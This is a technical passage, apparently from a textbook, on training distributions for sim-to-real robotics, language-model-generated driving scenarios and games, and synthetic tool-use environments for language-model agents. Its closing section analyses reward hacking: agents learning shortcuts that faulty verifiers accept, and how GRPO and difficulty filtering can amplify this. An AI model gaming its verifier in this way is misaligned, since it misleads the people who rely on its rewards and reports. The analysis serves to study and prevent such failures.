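1. *Choose the parameters.* These are the quantities that affect the push and that are uncertain or will vary in use, such as the box's mass, its friction and its center of mass.
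2. *Measure them.* The friction coefficient of a box is the tangent of the angle at which it starts to slide down a tilted board. If the angle is between 17 and 24 degrees in repeated trials, the coefficient is between 0.31 and 0.45. A range of 0.25 to 0.55 leaves some margin for surfaces that the engineer hasn't tried.
3. *Train,* and record the success rate at the default values as well as over the whole range.
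4. *Test on hardware,* and note how each attempt fails.
5. *Revise* the ranges or the simulator, and train again.

Ranges that are too narrow typically lead to good scores in simulation and bad ones on hardware. OpenAI also trained a vision network to estimate the cube's orientation. Without randomization, its error was 4.0 degrees on simulated images and 128.8 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. A gap like this can also mean the simulator lacks some effect altogether, so it helps to test the policy in simulation slightly outside its training range. If it does much worse there, the range is probably too narrow.

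When ranges are too wide, the policy does badly even in simulation, and often at the default parameter values too. Tiboni and colleagues trained ten policies to push a box while 17 parameters varied over their full ranges from the start. None learned meaningful behavior, and the success rate in simulation was 0.02%.

Some parameters should not vary independently, which can be hard to notice. The force that a two-fingered gripper needs is proportional to the object's mass divided by its friction coefficient. If mass and friction vary independently between 0.5 and 1.5 times their defaults, the required force varies ninefold, from one third of its default to three times its default. A robot without memory might learn to squeeze everything hard because some simulated objects are both heavy and slippery. The real workshop contains no such objects if all its heavy objects have rubber coatings.

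Plotting success against pairs of parameters can reveal this problem, because the failures cluster in one corner. Drawing the friction from a range that depends on the mass fixes it. The opposite mistake is to use one draw for two quantities that vary separately in reality, as with the three parked cars that shared one angle.

Sampling many parameters from independent ranges also means that most episodes have an extreme value for at least one parameter. With 17 parameters, only about 2% of episodes have every parameter in the middle 80% of its range ($0.8^{17} \approx 0.023$).

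### Letting the policy's success set the ranges

Tuning so many ranges by hand is slow, so Akkaya and colleagues automated it. Their *automatic domain randomization* starts with a single environment, which they calibrated to the real hand. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and draws the others from their own ranges. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. It moves the edge outward by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and inward if the average is below a lower threshold.

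In the first test, the robot hand had to turn a block to a series of target orientations. Each policy had 10 trials on the real hand, and a trial ended after 50 successes, a dropped block or a timeout.

| Training ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| Widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
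| Widened automatically, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

The simulation tests used the hand-set ranges, so they could not show that the first policy would fail on the robot. To compare how broad the ranges were, the researchers averaged the logarithms of their widths:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^{H} - \phi_i^{L}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the edges of the $i$-th range. The value was 0.393 for the longest run and at most −0.348 for the hand-set ranges. The difference of at least 0.741 means a typical range in the longest run was at least $e^{0.741} \approx 2.1$ times as wide. The longest run also used far more computing power, so the wider ranges don't explain its whole lead.

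The comparison also puts hand tuning at a slight disadvantage. An older policy with hand-set ranges averaged 18.8 successes when OpenAI first tested it, but only 4.0 when OpenAI retested it for the 2019 paper, presumably because the robot had changed in the meantime. The ranges had not been retuned for the new hardware. The results show how quickly hand-tuned ranges can go out of date, but they are weaker evidence that automatic widening beats careful tuning.

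On the Rubik's Cube, the best policy completed an average of 26.8 of the 43 moves in a full scramble and finished the scramble in 2 of 10 trials. It used sensors inside the cube, and with cameras alone it never finished the scramble.

Automatic widening uses its test episodes inefficiently, because each one provides information about a single edge. Tiboni and colleagues' method, DORAEMON, adjusts all parameters together. It looks for the broadest distribution $\nu_\phi$ on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

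$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{success}) \ge \alpha_s.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and $\alpha_s$ is the required success rate. The algorithm predicts the success rate under a new distribution by reweighting existing training episodes, using the same kind of probability weights that correct the failure count of a guided search. It limits how much the distribution can change per update, which keeps these weights reliable. If success falls too low, the algorithm moves to a nearby distribution on which the policy succeeds more often.

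Suppose a cart has to hold its position on a slope, and its motor can push with a force of at most half the cart's weight. The cart can stay in place on slopes of up to 30 degrees, since $\arcsin 0.5 = 30°$. With uniform ranges and $\alpha_s = 0.9$, training would widen to about 33 degrees in either direction. With $\alpha_s = 0.5$, it would widen to 60 degrees, where half of the episodes are impossible. (DORAEMON uses Beta distributions, so its exact results differ.) Tiboni and colleagues chose 0.5 for their experiments because broader training generalized well. However, performance declined late in training on two of six simulated tasks, and they suspect that settings that were too hard or impossible destabilized training.

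On a real robot arm that pushed a box with a hidden, shifting center of mass, the methods did as follows:

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the robot (30 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic widening | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

LSDR, a method from 2020, adjusts the training distribution so that the policy does well over a reference range the designer supplies. The real-world gap between it and DORAEMON, 18 successes against 14, could easily be chance. The gap is much clearer in simulation, where each method had 10,000 attempts.

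The designer's definition of success also becomes part of the task specification. When Tiboni and colleagues lowered the return that counted as success for a simulated one-legged robot, the algorithm widened the ranges further, and the typical return fell about as far as the new threshold allowed. A designer who sets a low threshold will get a policy that copes with more conditions but does worse in each, even if the reward function gives more reward for better performance.

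Other methods search within given ranges for informative settings. In *active domain randomization*, which Mehta and colleagues proposed in 2020, a second policy chooses the physics parameters and earns a reward when the robot behaves noticeably differently than in the default simulator. This can find weaknesses, but the method may also spend time on settings that the robot has mastered, because different behavior is sometimes correct, such as gripping a slippery object harder. *Adversarial* methods choose settings or disturbances that make the robot fail. They need some protection against impossible ones, which regret provides in the methods for choosing levels. Akkaya and colleagues used a milder version, in which untrained random networks disturbed the hand to stand in for physical effects that the simulator left out.

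### Ranges from recordings or from a language model

All of these methods widen ranges without consulting the real world after the initial calibration. *DROPO* (2022) instead fits the distribution to recordings of the real robot, which can come from another policy or from human demonstrations. Roughly, it searches for the distribution that makes the recorded movements most probable in simulation:

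$$\max_{\phi} \sum_t \log p\left(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t; \phi\right).$$

If boxes in the recordings slow down at different rates, the fitted distribution contains a range of friction values that explains the differences. The method is fairly safe because collecting the data doesn't require running an unfinished policy on the robot. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered the true distributions where these were known, and policies trained on its distributions worked on real robots without further training.

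Recordings can only be used to fit parameters that affect them. A box sliding freely on a level table slows down at the same rate whatever its mass, because friction increases in proportion to mass. The engineer therefore can't estimate mass from recordings of sliding boxes and has to record some pushes as well. Recordings from a dry floor also don't show how slippery the floor gets when wet, so if robots will work on wet floors, someone has to extend the friction range by hand.

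Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, had a language model choose the ranges, in three stages:

1. The language model writes reward functions, with instructions to include safety terms. The best one trains an initial policy in the default simulator.
2. The researchers' software tests this policy while changing one physics parameter at a time. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits for that parameter.
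3. The language model receives these limits, picks the parameters to vary and proposes ranges within the limits. The software trains a new policy for each proposal.

A four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster and 20% farther than one trained with an existing human-designed reward and ranges. In a cube-rotation task for a robot hand, the best policy completed nearly 300% more rotations than the human-designed one in the same time. The language model also wrote the rewards, so these figures don't isolate the effect of its ranges. Ma and colleagues found, however, that training directly on the tested limits worked less well than having the model narrow them first.

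The second stage never tests combinations of parameters, so it could allow both a heavy object and a slippery one even if the policy drops an object that is both. It also measures the tolerance of a policy trained without any variation, so a parameter that a policy could easily learn to adapt to may get too narrow a range.

### What theory says about memory and width

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves how well domain randomization can work under ideal conditions. The simulator has $M$ possible settings with the same reward function but different physics. One unknown setting matches the real world exactly. Training finds the policy with the best average return over all $M$ settings. The *gap*, which is the policy's regret on the real level, is the best possible return in the real world minus the policy's return there.

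For a policy with memory, over an episode of $H$ steps, the gap is at most of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

$D$ is an upper bound on the average time the robot needs to get from any state to any other under the fastest policy. Ignoring the logarithm, an episode 100 times as long has a gap only 10 times as large, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. In the worst case, every policy has a gap of at least order $\sqrt{DMH}$. The gap grows much more slowly if the settings are easy enough to tell apart, because the policy can identify its setting and then act optimally. For a policy without memory, the worst-case gap grows in proportion to $H$, as in the grip example, where the policy loses $w^2/3$ at every step.

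One step of the proof explains why the number of settings matters. Suppose that some policy has a gap of at most $C$ in every setting. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average gap is also at most $C$. No gap can be negative, so the gap in any one setting, including the real one, is at most $MC$. (The same reasoning gave the bound of $\varepsilon/\alpha$ for rare distinguishing levels.)

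With continuous ranges, no draw matches the real robot exactly, so Chen and colleagues replace $M$ with $1/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the probability of a draw close to the real robot, and add a small term for the remaining difference. Doubling one range then halves $\nu$, and doubling all 17 ranges in the box-pushing task would divide it by $2^{17}$, or about 131,000. The guarantee would become useless long before all 17 were doubled. But it only bounds the worst case, and OpenAI's robot hand did better with wider ranges. Neighboring settings usually call for similar behavior, so practice on one helps with the others.

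The bound on $D$ is the more questionable assumption for robots, because it rules out mistakes that can't be undone, such as a hand dropping a cube it cannot pick up again. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$ even with memory.

### Wide ranges or an accurate simulator

Some roboticists focus on *system identification*, tuning the simulator until it matches the physical robot. Tobin and colleagues considered this slow and error-prone, and pointed out that even a well-tuned simulator leaves out effects such as wear and play in the gears. But system identification can narrow the randomization range, and any unnecessary width makes the trained robot perform worse. In the grip example with the uneven loss, an engineer who could measure the required force to within 10% got a robot that squeezed 8% too hard instead of 48%.

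This argument is weaker for a policy with memory that can infer the friction, because a wide range hurts its performance only until it has done so. How much this matters depends largely on whether the robot can tolerate mistakes in the first few seconds. Akkaya and colleagues had the impression, though they didn't count, that their robot hand was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial. For a task like that, an accurate starting point is valuable even if the policy adapts well afterwards.

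The hardware experiments don't settle whether it is better to randomize widely or to calibrate the simulator. They date from 2019 to 2024, and most used 10 to 30 attempts per policy. OpenAI's comparison used manual ranges that no longer fitted the robot, and Tiboni and colleagues compared ways of randomizing without real data, so neither tested wide ranges against a freshly calibrated simulator. OpenAI also used both approaches. Calibrating the simulated hand improved performance significantly, and the automatic widening started from the calibrated values. For the cube, the researchers accepted a rough match and relied on randomization to cover the remaining differences.

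It seems sensible to measure quantities that stay the same for a given robot, such as finger length, and to set ranges for those that change from day to day or object to object, such as friction.

Neither approach helps with an effect that has no parameter in the simulator. Jiang and colleagues had randomized the physics for their furniture robot, but human operators still made 1,043 corrections over 227 real attempts. A second network learned from these corrections when and how to adjust the robot's movements. The combined system succeeded in 77% of attempts when the researchers deliberately made the real setup differ from the simulator, for example with camera errors or mismatched objects.

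Engineers can sometimes find the missing effect by replaying recorded actions in the simulator. When the OpenAI researchers did this, the last two joints of each simulated finger bent by about the same amount, while in the real hand one bent before the other. They added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger to reproduce the real motion.

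## Having language models write scenarios and game environments

In DrEureka, the language model only proposed ranges for parameters that the simulator already had. Other researchers use language models to write the level generator itself. Some give the model a sentence or a crash report and have it write a scenario program, usually in Scenic. Others have it write an entire game or simulator in ordinary code.

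A generated scenario program may fail to run, or it may run but produce scenes that don't match the request. It may also produce scenes that all match the request, but with probabilities that are unsuitable for training. The success rates researchers report for these systems mostly measure how often programs run and match the request, and seldom whether the probabilities are suitable.

### Getting a program that runs

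Public Scenic code is scarce, and much of it uses outdated syntax, so language models have had little to learn from. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only a description and an output format, and none of the 30 test programs it wrote compiled.

ScenicNL, a 2024 system, used a language model to turn Californian crash reports into Scenic programs. It retrieved examples for the prompt, chained several prompts, restricted the model's output to valid syntax, and gave the model compiler errors so it could repair its code. The ScenicNL paper reports that 90% of the programs were syntactically correct.

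Bauerfeind and colleagues compared 13 models and 14 ways of prompting them. Most models did better with retrieval, which finds the three stored descriptions most similar to the request and adds them, with their programs, to the prompt. For GPT-4o, three examples chosen without this search raised the share of programs that compiled from 0 to 37%, and three retrieved examples raised it to 67%. Adding documentation and step-by-step instructions to the retrieved examples raised the share to 87%, at about two cents per program.

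Compiling is a weak test, since even a file containing only comments compiles. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, had the highest compilation rate (90%), and 83% of its programs produced a simulation. But these simulations often left out key elements or added unwanted ones. Only 40% of the programs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compiled, although the simulations they produced were high quality.

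To measure meaning, Bauerfeind and colleagues had 11 researchers rate simulations from five models. GPT-4o scored 52.8 out of 100, while the human-checked reference programs scored 93.8. GPT-4o's score reflects reliability as well as quality, because only 20 of its 30 programs produced a simulation. If failures counted as zero, the 20 successes averaged about 79. Across the five models, the share of programs that produced a simulation correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.54). Similarity to the text of the reference program correlated more strongly (0.85), but for individual programs the best text measure reached only 0.34.

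### Writing the program in parts

*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits scenario writing into steps. The language model first sets the map, weather and car models. It then writes code for the spatial relations, the ego car, each of the other road users, and finally the restrictions. At each step it receives the code so far and similar snippets from a database.

They tested this on 123 descriptions from crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and CARLA's public benchmark. With Gemini 3 Flash, 76.4% of the programs ran in the simulator. A human evaluator scored how well those programs matched the meaning of their descriptions, giving an average of 76.1%. Multiplying the two percentages gives an overall score of 58.2%.

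The programs were least accurate about other road users, which matter most to a driving agent. They scored 58% for moving objects, compared with 91% for the road and 96% for weather and lighting. When Gao and colleagues also added retrieved passages from the Scenic documentation to the prompt, the share of programs that ran fell to 57%.

They also ran the method of Bauerfeind and colleagues on the same 123 descriptions, and only 16% of the programs it generated ran. On the method's original test set, more than 60% ran with most models. Success rates therefore depend heavily on the descriptions, and ScenicNL's 90% for syntactically correct programs is not comparable with Chat2Scenic's 76% for programs that run.

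### Letting a template or a solver do the rest

A language model can't make syntax errors in Scenic if it only fills in a form and a fixed template turns the form into a program. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses this method with GPT-4o mini. The model reads crash summaries and sketches, fills in fields for the weather, road, vehicles and traffic violations, then checks its entries against the crash report.

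In 50 cases, the environment and road entries all matched a form that a person had filled in. The results section gives match rates of 97% for vehicles and 98% for broken rules, but the abstract has these reversed. Two assessors also rated 20 of the 2,000 random variants of each scenario they examined. For two of the road layouts, over 80% of the ratings were a full match.

These scores measure how well the model extracts information from police reports, because the template supplies most of the distribution. If a report gives no speed, the template uses 10 meters per second and varies it between 8 and 12. If a report doesn't state the other vehicle's direction, the template has it approach head-on, because this is the most dangerous case. That default is reasonable for a safety test, but in training it would produce an oncoming vehicle whenever a report omitted the direction.

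*Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5 write constraints instead, such as "the other car is 10 meters from the intersection when the ego is 20 meters behind it". Each car follows a fixed path in stretches of constant acceleration. A car that starts a stretch at position $x$ with speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ is at position $x + vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after $t$ seconds. The constraint solver Z3 finds values for these quantities that satisfy every constraint.

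The ego may not drive as the solver expected, so the software updates the ego's position and solves the problem again as the simulation runs. In one test, the other car had to turn into a driveway 50 meters ahead of the ego. It turned while the ego was still far away when the plan was fixed, but waited until the ego came close enough when the software replanned.

For each description, Rong and colleagues wrote a function that checked whether the simulated motion had the right route, interaction and timing, within a set tolerance. This is a stricter test of meaning than comparing program text, and more repeatable than asking people to rate videos. Their method for generating scenarios succeeded more often than a learned traffic model, but the tests had only one other vehicle and one map, and they did not measure realism.

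If the other car always replans its timing to make the conflict happen, an agent trained in that scenario can't learn that driving more slowly sometimes avoids the conflict.

| System | What the model writes | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScenicNL | A whole program, with repairs | Valid syntax | 90% |
| GPT-4o in the comparison by Bauerfeind and colleagues | A whole program | Expert ratings | 52.8 out of 100 |
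| Chat2Scenic | A program in parts | Share that runs × human score for meaning | 58% |
| Extended Scenic DSL | A form for a template | Match with a human-written form | 97–100% by component |
| Language to constraints | Constraints for a solver | Programmed checks of the simulated motion | Better than a learned traffic model |

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose an engineer asks for a program in which "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". This sentence contains no numbers or probabilities, so the language model, or a template behind it, has to invent them. Each choice gives the driving agent something to rely on:

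| Left open by the request | A possible choice | What the agent could come to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the car when the pedestrian appears | 15 to 30 meters | There is always room to stop |
| Speed of the car | 8 to 12 m/s | Nothing happens at higher speeds |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 1.4 m/s | Nobody runs |
| Side of the road | Always the right | The left is safe |
| Reaction of the pedestrian | Steps back if the car is close | Pedestrians get out of the way |
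| Light and weather | Clear, at noon | People are easy to see |
| Appearance of the van | One white model | White vans mean danger |
| Vans with nobody behind them | None | Every van hides a pedestrian |

Some of these choices are fixed in existing tools. When a request doesn't clearly specify the weather, Chat2Scenic defaults to a clear noon, so the agent would never encounter this pedestrian at night. Safa and colleagues' grammar lists only cars and trucks as road users, so someone would first have to add pedestrians.

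Two programs can both fit the request and differ only in the distance at which the pedestrian appears. One author writes `Range(15, 30)` to give the car a fair chance of stopping. Another writes `Range(5, 20)`, reasoning that a hidden pedestrian is dangerous because there is so little warning.

Assume that the car starts to brake 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian appears and slows by 7 meters per second every second. From a speed $v$, it needs

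$$0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7}$$

meters to stop, which is 10.1 meters at 10 m/s and 3.3 meters at 5 m/s. With the second program, a car at 10 m/s therefore hits the pedestrian whenever the distance is between 5 and 10.1 meters, or in about 34% of episodes. Let a collision cost 100 points and slowing down beside the van cost 1 point.

| Driver | Average score, 15–30 m | Average score, 5–20 m |
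|---|---|---|
| Keeps to 10 m/s, brakes on seeing the pedestrian | 0 | −34 |
| Slows to 5 m/s beside the van, brakes on seeing the pedestrian | −1 | −1 |

Although both programs use the same reward function, the first trains a driver that passes parked vans at full speed, and the second trains one that slows down for them.

The share of vans that hide a pedestrian also matters, as it did with the hidden red-light runners. With the second program's distances, slowing down is worthwhile if a pedestrian steps out from behind more than about 3% of vans (1/34). If the request is taken literally, a pedestrian steps out from behind every van.

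The scoring methods above would hardly distinguish the two programs. A person who watches one video of each would see a pedestrian step out from behind a van both times. Changing `Range(15, 30)` to `Range(5, 20)` takes two single-character edits, so two 1,000-character versions would be about 99.8% similar.

### Translating existing environments into fast code

Early systems such as OMNI-EPIC and EnvGen, both from 2024, had a language model write task code for a fixed simulator. To keep the supply of tasks open-ended, OMNI-EPIC also used a model of what people find interesting. With a fixed simulator, a language model can't introduce mechanics that the engine doesn't support.

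Octax (2025) speeds up arcade games for CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s, by running them in JAX on graphics processors, much as PuzzleJAX did for PuzzleScript. Writing a JAX version of a game by hand usually takes months of specialized work.

Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had a coding agent, Gemini 3 Flash, do this translation. They call two environments equivalent if the same seed and actions always produce the same observations, rewards and endings. For physics simulations, they allow small numerical differences. The agent has to pass four levels of checks, and repairs the code after each failure:

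1. *Components.* Tests cover individual parts, for instance whether a matrix that should be symmetric is symmetric.
2. *Interactions.* The parts have to produce correct results together.
3. *Whole episodes.* Both versions play 100 episodes with the same seeds and actions, and the software compares every step.
4. *Trained policies.* An agent trained in one version has to do equally well in the other.

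| Environment | Steps per second in training, before | After | Cost of translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battles | 681 | 15.2 million | About $6 |
| Pong | 854,000 | 35.5 million | $0.05 |
| Pokémon card game | 23,000 | 153,000 | $4.98 |
| Game Boy emulator | 9,900 | 14,500 | $0.43 |

The speedup for Pokémon battles is so large because the original, a server for human players, handled battles one after another. The $6 cost is an extrapolation from five of about 30 modules. The translated version of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was only 4% faster than a physics engine that Google's programmers had already optimized.

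The tests of individual components were essential for HalfCheetah. When the agent could only compare whole episodes, it failed to find the bugs in 42 attempts. With all the levels of tests, it found them in five attempts. The tests also caught a mistake in an early version of the card game, which used rules from a different trading card game.

The evidence of equivalence is good but incomplete. A difference that affects one episode in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 test episodes ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Karten and colleagues note that a stronger policy may reach states that earlier tests never covered. For HalfCheetah, they allowed a difference in average return of up to 100 points. Policies trained in the new version averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the original, a difference of 107, but they marked the two as equivalent in their results table. The scores varied by about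 600 points between training runs, so this comparison couldn't detect small differences.

An equivalent translation also keeps the original environment distribution. A perfect translation of CoinRun would still put the coin at the end of every level, and agents could learn much faster to pursue the proxy goal of reaching the end.

### Writing and changing whole games

In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write each game as a single JavaScript file from a short description and a fixed prompt. A person can play the file in a browser, and an agent can train on the same file without one. For training, the researchers removed the browser and wrote their own software to draw the images, which made the games run 117 times faster.

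The 24 main games imitate 8 Atari games and 16 from Procgen. With a small neural network, agents trained at an average of 1.07 million steps per second on a machine with four H100 graphics processors. A larger network reduced this to 350,000.

An automatic check confirms that each game has the standard interface for reinforcement learning, then plays the same random actions in two copies of the game and requires identical images. All the games passed at the first attempt, but a game with the wrong rules would also pass if it applied them consistently. Truong and colleagues rely on people playing the games to find such mistakes. They report no step-by-step comparison with the original games, so the speed comparisons are between similar games rather than equivalent ones.

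Using a language model to write games helps in studying goals mainly because it makes the games easy to change. For example, a researcher with a JavaScript version of CoinRun can ask the model to put the coin on a random reachable platform and leave everything else alone. An agent trained on levels from the original level generator can then play levels from the changed one.

Whether a changed game tests the agent's goal depends on what changed. Truong and colleagues made these four variants, among others:

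- *Frostbite in a jungle* has new graphics and the same rules. A drop in score here would suggest that the agent relied on the look of the original.
- *Q\*bert on a big map* replaces the pyramid with a much larger flat area, which tests exploration as well as the goal.
- *Breakout with three balls* also has smaller bricks and no replacement for lost balls, so it would be hard to attribute a failure to any single change.
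- *Flappy Bird with hoops* asks the player to fall through a hoop instead of flying through gaps. This changes the intended goal, so an agent that still looks for gaps hasn't misgeneralized the old one.

In PlayTrain's main experiments, the researchers trained agents on both the originals and the variants, but did not test how well agents trained on the originals perform on the variants. PlayTrain makes such tests easy to run, but has not yet provided results from them.

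To compare the same levels before and after a code change, a researcher has to keep the change from altering unrelated random draws. If the new code draws the coin's position before it builds the terrain, the extra draw shifts all the later ones, so seed 7 produces different platforms and enemies as well as a different coin position. Drawing the coin's position from a separate random number generator avoids this. The researcher can check by printing the terrain for 100 seeds from both versions and confirming that it is identical.

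### Reviewing a generated program

The same review works for scenario programs and games, and most of it doesn't require training an agent.

The reviewer lists the random draws and constants, as in the audit for false cues, and also notes whether each came from the request, the language model or a default. In the pedestrian program, only the pedestrian, the van and their rough positions come from the request. The reviewer should replace invented numbers with measured ones where possible, and otherwise make the ranges wide enough to include the cases that matter.

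The distribution of accepted scenes may differ from the ranges written in the program, as in the badly parked car example. The reviewer therefore draws 100 scenes, plots the main quantities and watches some of the episodes, including those with extreme values.

A reviewer can test a program by running simple policies in it. Three are enough for the pedestrian program: a driver that brakes when it sees the pedestrian, one that slows down beside vans, and one that never moves. If braking on seeing the pedestrian always works, the program doesn't train agents to be careful near vans. If every policy crashes, the pedestrian may be impossible to avoid. If the car that never moves gets the best score, the reward needs to be changed. For a game, the reviewer can use a script that always moves right, or an agent that can't see the goal.

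*Compare many programs.* A language model may make the same choice every time, even when each program looks sensible on its own. The reviewer therefore generates, say, 200 programs from differently worded requests and records the map, the weather, the side of the road and so on for each. A simple measure of variety is the effective number of values,

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of programs with value $i$. If the programs use four kinds of weather equally often, $N$ is 4. If 85% have a clear noon and the other three have 5% each, $N$ is about 1.4. The reviewer should also look at pairs of properties, because the pedestrian might come from the left only at night.

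The success rates for Chat2Scenic and the other scenario systems don't measure this kind of repetition, because each program or simulation is scored separately. A system could have a perfect score and still put every pedestrian on the right-hand side. Chat2Scenic's design guarantees some repetition, because it defaults to clear noon whenever a request doesn't clearly specify the weather.

If a language model always makes the same choice, asking it for more programs won't change that. It is more reliable to sample the values it neglects outside the model and put them into the request or the program. Bauerfeind and colleagues did something similar when their Scenic programs had too little variety in weather, vehicles and types of road user. They wrote a template with placeholders, and a short script filled these with values from distributions they had chosen.

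## Building environments that train language-model agents

Developers also have language models build the environments in which other language models train as agents. The agent receives a written request, such as "buy a red mug", and calls software tools until it determines that the task is complete. Its environment consists of a task prompt, a set of tools, an initial state (for example, the contents of a shop's database) and a verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether the agent completed the task and supplies the reward based on that result.

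In the mazes, a single reward function covered every level. Buying a mug and moving a meeting need different checks, so each task gets its own verifier, $v_\theta$. Training then maximizes

$$V(\pi;\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\big[P(v_\theta \text{ accepts the result of } \pi \text{ on } \theta)\big].$$

A set of 10,000 tasks has 10,000 verifiers that act as reward functions, and some of them will be wrong. Sampling a task also samples any faults in its verifier, so these faults are part of the environment distribution.

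### From an app to a finished task

A survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, distinguishes symbolic synthesis, in which explicit rules such as code determine what each action does, from neural synthesis, in which a neural network predicts it. SynthAPI, a pipeline that Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, describe, is symbolic. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write everything, and builds a shopping task like this:

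1. *Choose a domain.* The apps are spread evenly over eight categories, such as shopping and finance. The model names an app and lists what users can do in it, such as returning an item.
2. *Build the tools.* The model writes Python definitions of products, carts and orders, then functions that read or change them. The agent will use these functions as its tools.
3. *Write the task.* The pipeline draws a few entries from the list of things users can do, and the model writes instructions that involve them. It sees its earlier instructions, which makes repeats less likely.
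4. *Write the verifier.* This is a Python function that examines the database before and after the agent's work and returns 1 or 0.
5. *Fill the database.* The model adds the minimum that the task requires, here a red mug and a user account, and then optional batches of distracting data.
6. *Write a solver.* This program completes the task with full access to the database.
7. *Filter.* The pipeline keeps the task only if the verifier rejects the untouched database and accepts the solver's result.

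Step 5 can determine whether the agent has to read the whole request. If the shop sells only one mug, an agent that ignores the color gets the same reward as one that checks it. Adding a blue mug to the database makes this a distinguishing level. SynthAPI can also pair one instruction with several databases.

Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks for 64 apps with 10,472 tools, and trained 849 models on different selections of them. Because reinforcement learning would have been impractical for so many models, a stronger model attempted each task up to four times, and the smaller models learned to imitate its first successful attempt. As the number of tasks grew, adding apps and databases helped more than adding tasks to the same apps. A formula that included these choices predicted the scores of the largest runs with an average error of 0.029 on a normalized scale, versus 0.171 for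 a formula based only on the number of tasks. Across three benchmarks, the resulting agents beat agents trained on an earlier large dataset by an average of 30.5 percentage points. Because the gains come from imitation, they don't show that the same mix of tasks would be best for reinforcement learning.

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, and used reinforcement learning to train agents. They report that the agents generalized well to three benchmarks for which they had not tailored the environments. Their pipeline writes the tasks before the database, so that the database contains what the tasks need. If generated code crashes, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to repair it. To save money, the researchers tolerated errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage. Generating 100 samples cost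 \$57.09, of which \$2.21 went to verifiers. *AutoForge* (2025) instead starts from tool documentation and generates a sequence of tool calls before the task.

Designers often filter tasks by difficulty too, partly because of how the training algorithm works. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice for language models, the agent makes a group of attempts at each task. Each attempt is weighted in the update by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all attempts pass or all fail, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

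### A wrong mug and 300 faulty verifiers

Suppose the verifier for the red mug only checks for a new mug order. It rejects the untouched database, because there is no order yet, and it accepts the solver's red mug. The task therefore passes SynthAPI's filter, although an agent could buy a blue mug and still get the reward. The filter never tries a wrong solution. It also can't catch a misunderstanding that affects the instruction, the verifier and the solver, which can easily happen when one model writes all three.

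Suppose 300 of 10,000 training tasks (3%) reward a wrong solution that is easier than the right one. Filtering by difficulty can raise that share. If the model never solves 60% of the 9,700 sound tasks and the designer removes these, 3,880 sound tasks remain. All 300 faulty tasks also remain, because the model sometimes finds their easy solution, and they now make up about 7% of the set.

Whether the wrong solution is worth learning depends on how well the agent does without it. Assume that the agent solves 40% of all tasks honestly, and that a shortcut always works on the faulty 3% and never elsewhere. An agent that always takes the shortcut earns an average reward of 0.03, far below the 0.40 for honest work. But an agent that can recognize the faulty tasks earns

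$$0.97 \times 0.40 + 0.03 \times 1 = 0.418.$$

An agent that works honestly and tries the shortcut only after failing gets the same average, and it only needs to recognize its own failure. On very hard tasks, where honest work succeeds 1% of the time, even an agent that always takes the shortcut gets a higher average than one that never does.

An average gain of 0.018 can matter because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If seven honest attempts fail and one shortcut passes, the shortcut gets a weight of $0.875/0.331 \approx 2.6$ and each honest attempt gets a negative one. If some honest attempts also pass, they get the same weight as the shortcut. Faulty verifiers should therefore do the most damage on tasks that the model can't yet solve.

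"Get the verifier to accept" is a proxy goal that calls for the same behavior as the intended goal on the 9,700 sound tasks. The 300 faulty tasks are distinguishing levels, where the two goals call for different behavior, but their reward favors the proxy goal, so adding more of them would make things worse. Each faulty verifier misspecifies the reward, and the agent's resulting behavior on sound tasks depends on how it generalizes.

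### When faulty verifiers change the policy

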